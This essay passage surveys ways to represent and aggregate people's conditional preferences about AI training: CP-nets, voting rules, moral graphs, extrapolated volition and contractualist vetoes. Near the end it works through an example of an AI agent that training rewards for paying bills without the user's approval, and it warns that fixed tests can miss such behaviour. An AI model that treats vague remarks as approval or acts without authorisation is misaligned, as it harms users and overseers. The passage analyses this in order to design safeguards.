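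Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In their experiment, raters followed two sets of instructions, to prefer helpful answers and to prefer harmless ones, and the ranges showed where these conflicted. The method would probably also show that novelists disagree sharply about AI training. It wouldn't show that the fee explains the disagreement, so developers would still need to record the condition.

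The usual format for preferences can represent some conditions. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) defines a preference as the probability that people prefer one response to another given a context, which for language models is the prompt. A prompt can include the fact that the user is 15 years old, but it will hardly ever include whether the developer has paid the writers whose work it used.

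### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores conditions explicitly. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a graph with a node for each thing a person has preferences about. An arrow from one node to another means the person's preference about the second depends on the first. Each node has a table listing the person's preferences for each combination of values of the nodes with arrows pointing to it, all else being equal.

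In their simplest example, a man choosing dinner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. He wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These statements are enough to rank all four dinners, from fish soup with white wine at the top to vegetable soup with white wine at the bottom.

A novelist's condition can have the same structure:

| Node | Depends on | Preference |
|---|---|---|
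| Fee | Nothing | An offer over no offer |
| Training | Fee | With an offer, allow over refuse; without one, refuse over allow |

The network implies a complete ranking:

$$\text{offer, allow} \succ \text{offer, refuse} \succ \text{no offer, refuse} \succ \text{no offer, allow}$$

To find the best outcome, a program starts with the facts it can't change. It then goes through the remaining nodes in order, picking each one's preferred value given the nodes it depends on. If the company has decided not to offer a fee, the program picks "refuse". The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, so a network could hold dozens of conditions.

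Some conditions are harder to represent in such a network. Suppose the novelist wants an audit if the company trains on her book, but otherwise doesn't care whether it publishes one. A network that records her as indifferent to audits and also makes her acceptance depend on an audit is inconsistent, because it implies that she prefers training with an audit to no training, and no training to training without an audit, yet is indifferent between training with and without one. Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging nodes in such cases, so that the novelist would rank three options: training with an audit, no training, and training without an audit. This is probably the right form for many necessary conditions, since people seldom care about an audit of something that doesn't affect them.

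CP-nets also leave out how strongly people hold their preferences, so they can't show whether a larger fee would make up for a missing audit. Boutilier and colleagues deliberately set risk aside, but a developer often has to plan before it knows which conditions it can meet.

### When a condition may not hold

Of the 100 people in the earlier example, 20 accept AI training unconditionally, 30 accept it only if paid, 30 accept it only if an audit is published, and 20 always refuse. If the developer will certainly pay but has only a 50% chance of getting an audit published, expected acceptance is 20 + 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 people.

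Yet there is no outcome in which 65 people have agreed. If the audit appears, 80 have, and if it falls through, only 50 have. The gap depends on how people combine their conditions:

| What the 60 people in the middle want | Expected acceptance | Audit appears | Audit falls through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 want payment, 30 want an audit | 65 | 80 | 50 |
| All want both | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| All want either one | 80 | 80 | 80 |

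The average is useful for budgeting, such as estimating how many licences the developer will have to pay for, but the developer can't treat it as permission to use anyone's work. In the first population, a developer that starts training on the work of all 80 people and then loses its auditor has used the work of 30 who never agreed to training without an audit. It would do better to start with the other 50 and add the 30 once the audit is published. Some of the 30 might accept a serious promise of an audit, but the developer has to ask them, because it can't infer this from their answers about a completed audit.

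### Adding up everybody's preferences

An alignment target has to represent each person's preferences correctly. When people set different conditions, somebody also has to decide whose conditions the developer must meet.

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, offers voting rules. Developers already combine conflicting feedback, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should openly choose which rule they use. In one of the paper's examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues expect that a principled method using a wide range of people would be fairer, overlook less and win broader support. They add that the method could also determine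 which data developers train on and which systems they build, so it could cover payment and audits as well as a chatbot's behaviour.

But a ranking that a developer stored before a condition failed can be misleading afterwards. Suppose 100 people rank three options:

| Option | 45 people | 55 people | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and pay authors | 2nd | 1st | 155 |
| Train without paying | 1st | 3rd | 90 |
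| Don't train | 3rd | 2nd | 55 |

Under Borda count, a first place earns two points and a second place one, and training with payment wins. If the developer then finds that it can't pay and falls back on the second-ranked option, it trains without paying, even though 55 of the 100 people would rather it didn't train at all. A standard reward model could make the same mistake, because it also ranks options by Borda count. Recounting without the option that has become impossible fixes this.

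Even with a new count, a majority can still waive a minority's condition. If the 55 were readers who wanted free training and the 45 were the authors, the authors would lose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that favour options with broad approval over options that please one half of the population at the expense of the other. Such a rule would protect the authors better, but somebody has to choose it for that purpose.

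### Values that belong to a context

Averaging people's values loses what they know about when each value applies. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make this objection to voting in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and propose the moral graph instead. They argue that much disagreement arises only because people live in different circumstances, so an alignment target should record each value with its context.

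Researchers tested this with 500 Americans and three contentious requests, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. A chatbot asked each participant what they would pay attention to when answering, and turned the reply into a short description of a value. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links between them, and 89% of participants thought it was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

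In a moral graph, a link applies only in its context. If the context changes, the model has to look for another value, and if the graph doesn't contain one, the model uses its own discretion. This structure suits conditions that a model can check during a conversation, such as whether the user is in distress.

This method is poorly suited to conditions about payment. Klingefjord and colleagues filter out things people want only as a means to something else, and Edelman and colleagues give acquiring wealth as an example of what such a method should exclude. If a novelist wants a fee to pay her rent, the interview might turn that condition into a value like "fairness to artists", which a company could claim to honour without paying her.

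### What people would want if they knew more

People often attach or omit a condition because of a mistaken belief. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his words without helping him. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, as far as those wishes agree.

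On this view, an unmet condition matters only if people would still insist on it once they understood the facts. An author who accepted training because she wrongly believed the company paid for books hasn't really accepted it. A man who demanded an audit because he feared a model could leak his medical records might not need one if no such leak were possible.

Yudkowsky also wants objections to count for more than approval. He suggests that a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might yield to a strong, clear preference of 10%, and that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes are too unpredictable, the AI should leave the matter open rather than guess. These rules would protect people who accept AI only on certain conditions much better than a majority vote would. But he was unsure how firmly to build them in, and later in the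 same text he made the rules about agreement optional.

Nobody knows how to compute what humanity would want under such conditions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves the idea for extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets. Researchers can try a modest version today by telling people the facts and asking them again. Yudkowsky says that humans shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. In his example, if a friend named Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

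### Terms that people can justify to each other

Because people's moral beliefs differ widely, Gabriel (2020) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their differences, rather than to discover the true morality and program it in. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper in the same tradition, adds that such agreement prevents one party from imposing its view on the others.

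Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply the idea to copyright. If a developer asked users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, most might say yes, and their combined answers would favour the model. The researchers suggest that copyright holders could have a veto, because mutual respect requires taking ownership claims seriously. If a condition protected by a veto isn't met, the use stops, however many people would enjoy it. They also argue that this approach is more realistic than maximising everyone's preferences, since companies and governments that mostly follow their own interests can still agree on rules that benefit them all.

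A theory that gives people a veto is the best fit for a necessary condition, but not every condition deserves a veto. A demand for $5,000 per book may be reasonable and a demand for $1 billion isn't, but the theory doesn't define which demands are reasonable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that the rules should come from a fair process of public deliberation and that people should actively endorse them.

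Negotiating with every author would also be far too slow. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes approximating full agreement when time and resources are short. A legal licence with one standard fee for every book could be such an approximation. It would satisfy authors whose condition is payment, but an author who would never agree at any price would be paid anyway and lose her right to refuse.

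### Exaggerated demands

People have a reason to exaggerate a condition once it can stop a project or raise a fee. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person would honestly rate an answer 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6, for an average of 5. The first person can lower the average to 4 by claiming to rate it 0. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 either way, so he gains nothing by lying.

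The median gives a rater no reason to exaggerate, because he wants the result to be close to his honest rating. Authors who name a fee want more money. Suppose five authors would accept $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, and the company pays each the median of the sums they name. If they are honest, each gets $3,000. If the author who would accept $1,000 claims to need $10,000, each gets $4,000. A fixed, final offer is safer because nobody gains by rejecting a fee she would be happy with.

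Defenders of voting can reply that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty, so the aim is to pick one that is hard to exploit. Klingefjord and colleagues think people find it harder to fake a value when an interviewer asks about choices they have made, though they acknowledge that malicious participants would require other safeguards. Yudkowsky's proposal would in theory make lying pointless because the AI would work from an accurate model of each person's mind, but no such AI exists. Having to justify a condition to others rules out some absurd demands, but a determined opponent of AI can always give a respectable reason for requiring an audit that no company could pass.

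### Conditions that people have given up on

Some people have stopped asking for conditions, like the programmer in Kyi and colleagues' interviews who thought he had no choice. Edelman and colleagues argue that preference rankings can't reveal this, because someone who puts career before relationships gives the same ranking whether the reason is ambition or social pressure.

Some researchers want alignment targets to record the reasons for people's choices, so that AI systems and institutions can tell whether someone changed their mind after reflection or just gave in. Votes and ratings don't show this difference unless someone also collects the reasons. The researchers acknowledge that their work is still mostly theoretical.

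Correcting for resignation is also risky. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether a developer that adjusts people's answers to reveal their "true" values might remove valuable information, or even use the adjustment to discard inconvenient feedback. For example, a company could dismiss authors' opposition to training as fear, or a campaign group could dismiss their acceptance of it as resignation.

A survey could more safely ask the question by first telling a random half of programmers that their employer will respect a refusal and that refusing won't affect their careers. If many more of them refuse than in the other half, some programmers who seemed to accept the terms were resigned to them and had a condition they didn't express. Principles that people can justify to each other handle such hidden conditions best, because they require the company to show that its terms are fair to programmers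 even when programmers no longer complain about them.

### Conditions that conflict

Some conditions conflict, so one system can't meet them all. Many users of AI assistants don't want people to read their conversations, but other members of the public may accept these assistants only if humans monitor conversations for dangerous requests.

Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate AI systems for people who disagree to a group splitting up when it can't agree on a restaurant. A company could sell one assistant with human review and another without it. But a national government may need a single system for everybody, and separate systems don't help people who bear the risks of an assistant they never chose to use. Halpern and colleagues describe training several reward models that together reproduce the public's disagreements. The company could then let each user pick one of the resulting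 systems or choose between them at random. Letting users pick respects their conditions, but random choice can violate them, because a user who insists on privacy doesn't get half of what she wants when people read half of her conversations.

Developers may not notice such a conflict. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison from each person, the data look the same whether nobody cares or the population is evenly split between strong, opposing views. Under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell these populations apart. By asking each person for one more comparison, a developer could then find out whether a 50–50 result hides people who would refuse.

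The moral graph resolves some conflicts by finding a value that both sides think is wiser than their own. About 4% of the time, Klingefjord and colleagues found no such value and left the question open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a decision could harm most, and in serious disagreements perhaps giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. The milder version is sensible because a user who dislikes human review can usually leave, while a bystander endangered by the assistant's advice can't. Giving all the weight to the strongest objector would reward exaggeration.

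### Who decides that a condition holds

Even when a condition is recorded perfectly, someone has to judge whether it has been met. For example, an AI instructed to act alone only when the stakes are low must decide what counts as low. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied, and cites findings that in a substantial share of the preference data used to train models, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer.

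Letting an AI system judge whether a condition holds is dangerous if the system gains by deciding that it does. Suppose an AI agent may pay a bill only if the user has approved it, and it earns 1 point in training for every bill it pays. If checkers catch one in ten unapproved payments and deduct 5 points for each, an unapproved payment still earns 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average. Training would reward the agent for treating a vague remark as approval, and even for paying with no approval at all. The penalty would have to be 200 points to make waiting the better choice whenever the agent is less than 95% sure of approval, because at 95% the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.1 × 200 = 1 point, the same as the reward for paying.

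Raising the penalty or checking more often would help, but taking the judgement away from the agent is more reliable. For example, the bank could reject any payment without a code that only the user can issue. Where that isn't possible, Yudkowsky's advice to leave unclear cases open is a good default, since a late payment usually does less damage than an unauthorised one.

Razeghi shows that a test on a fixed set of answers can miss failures if the system gives different answers in use. Auditors should therefore examine payments that an agent actually made to learn whether it respects approval.

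Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that current methods let the people who label training data decide which principle takes priority, with almost no scrutiny. They warn of "alignment-washing", in which the process gives a false impression of ethical compliance. They propose measuring how labellers prioritise principles, which would at least make those decisions visible.

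Like the agent that pays bills, a developer that can declare its own audit satisfactory is tempted to do so, because it can then start training. Someone with nothing to gain from the answer should check the condition. If the condition is payment, an organisation that represents authors could hold the digital copies of their books and release them only when the money has arrived.
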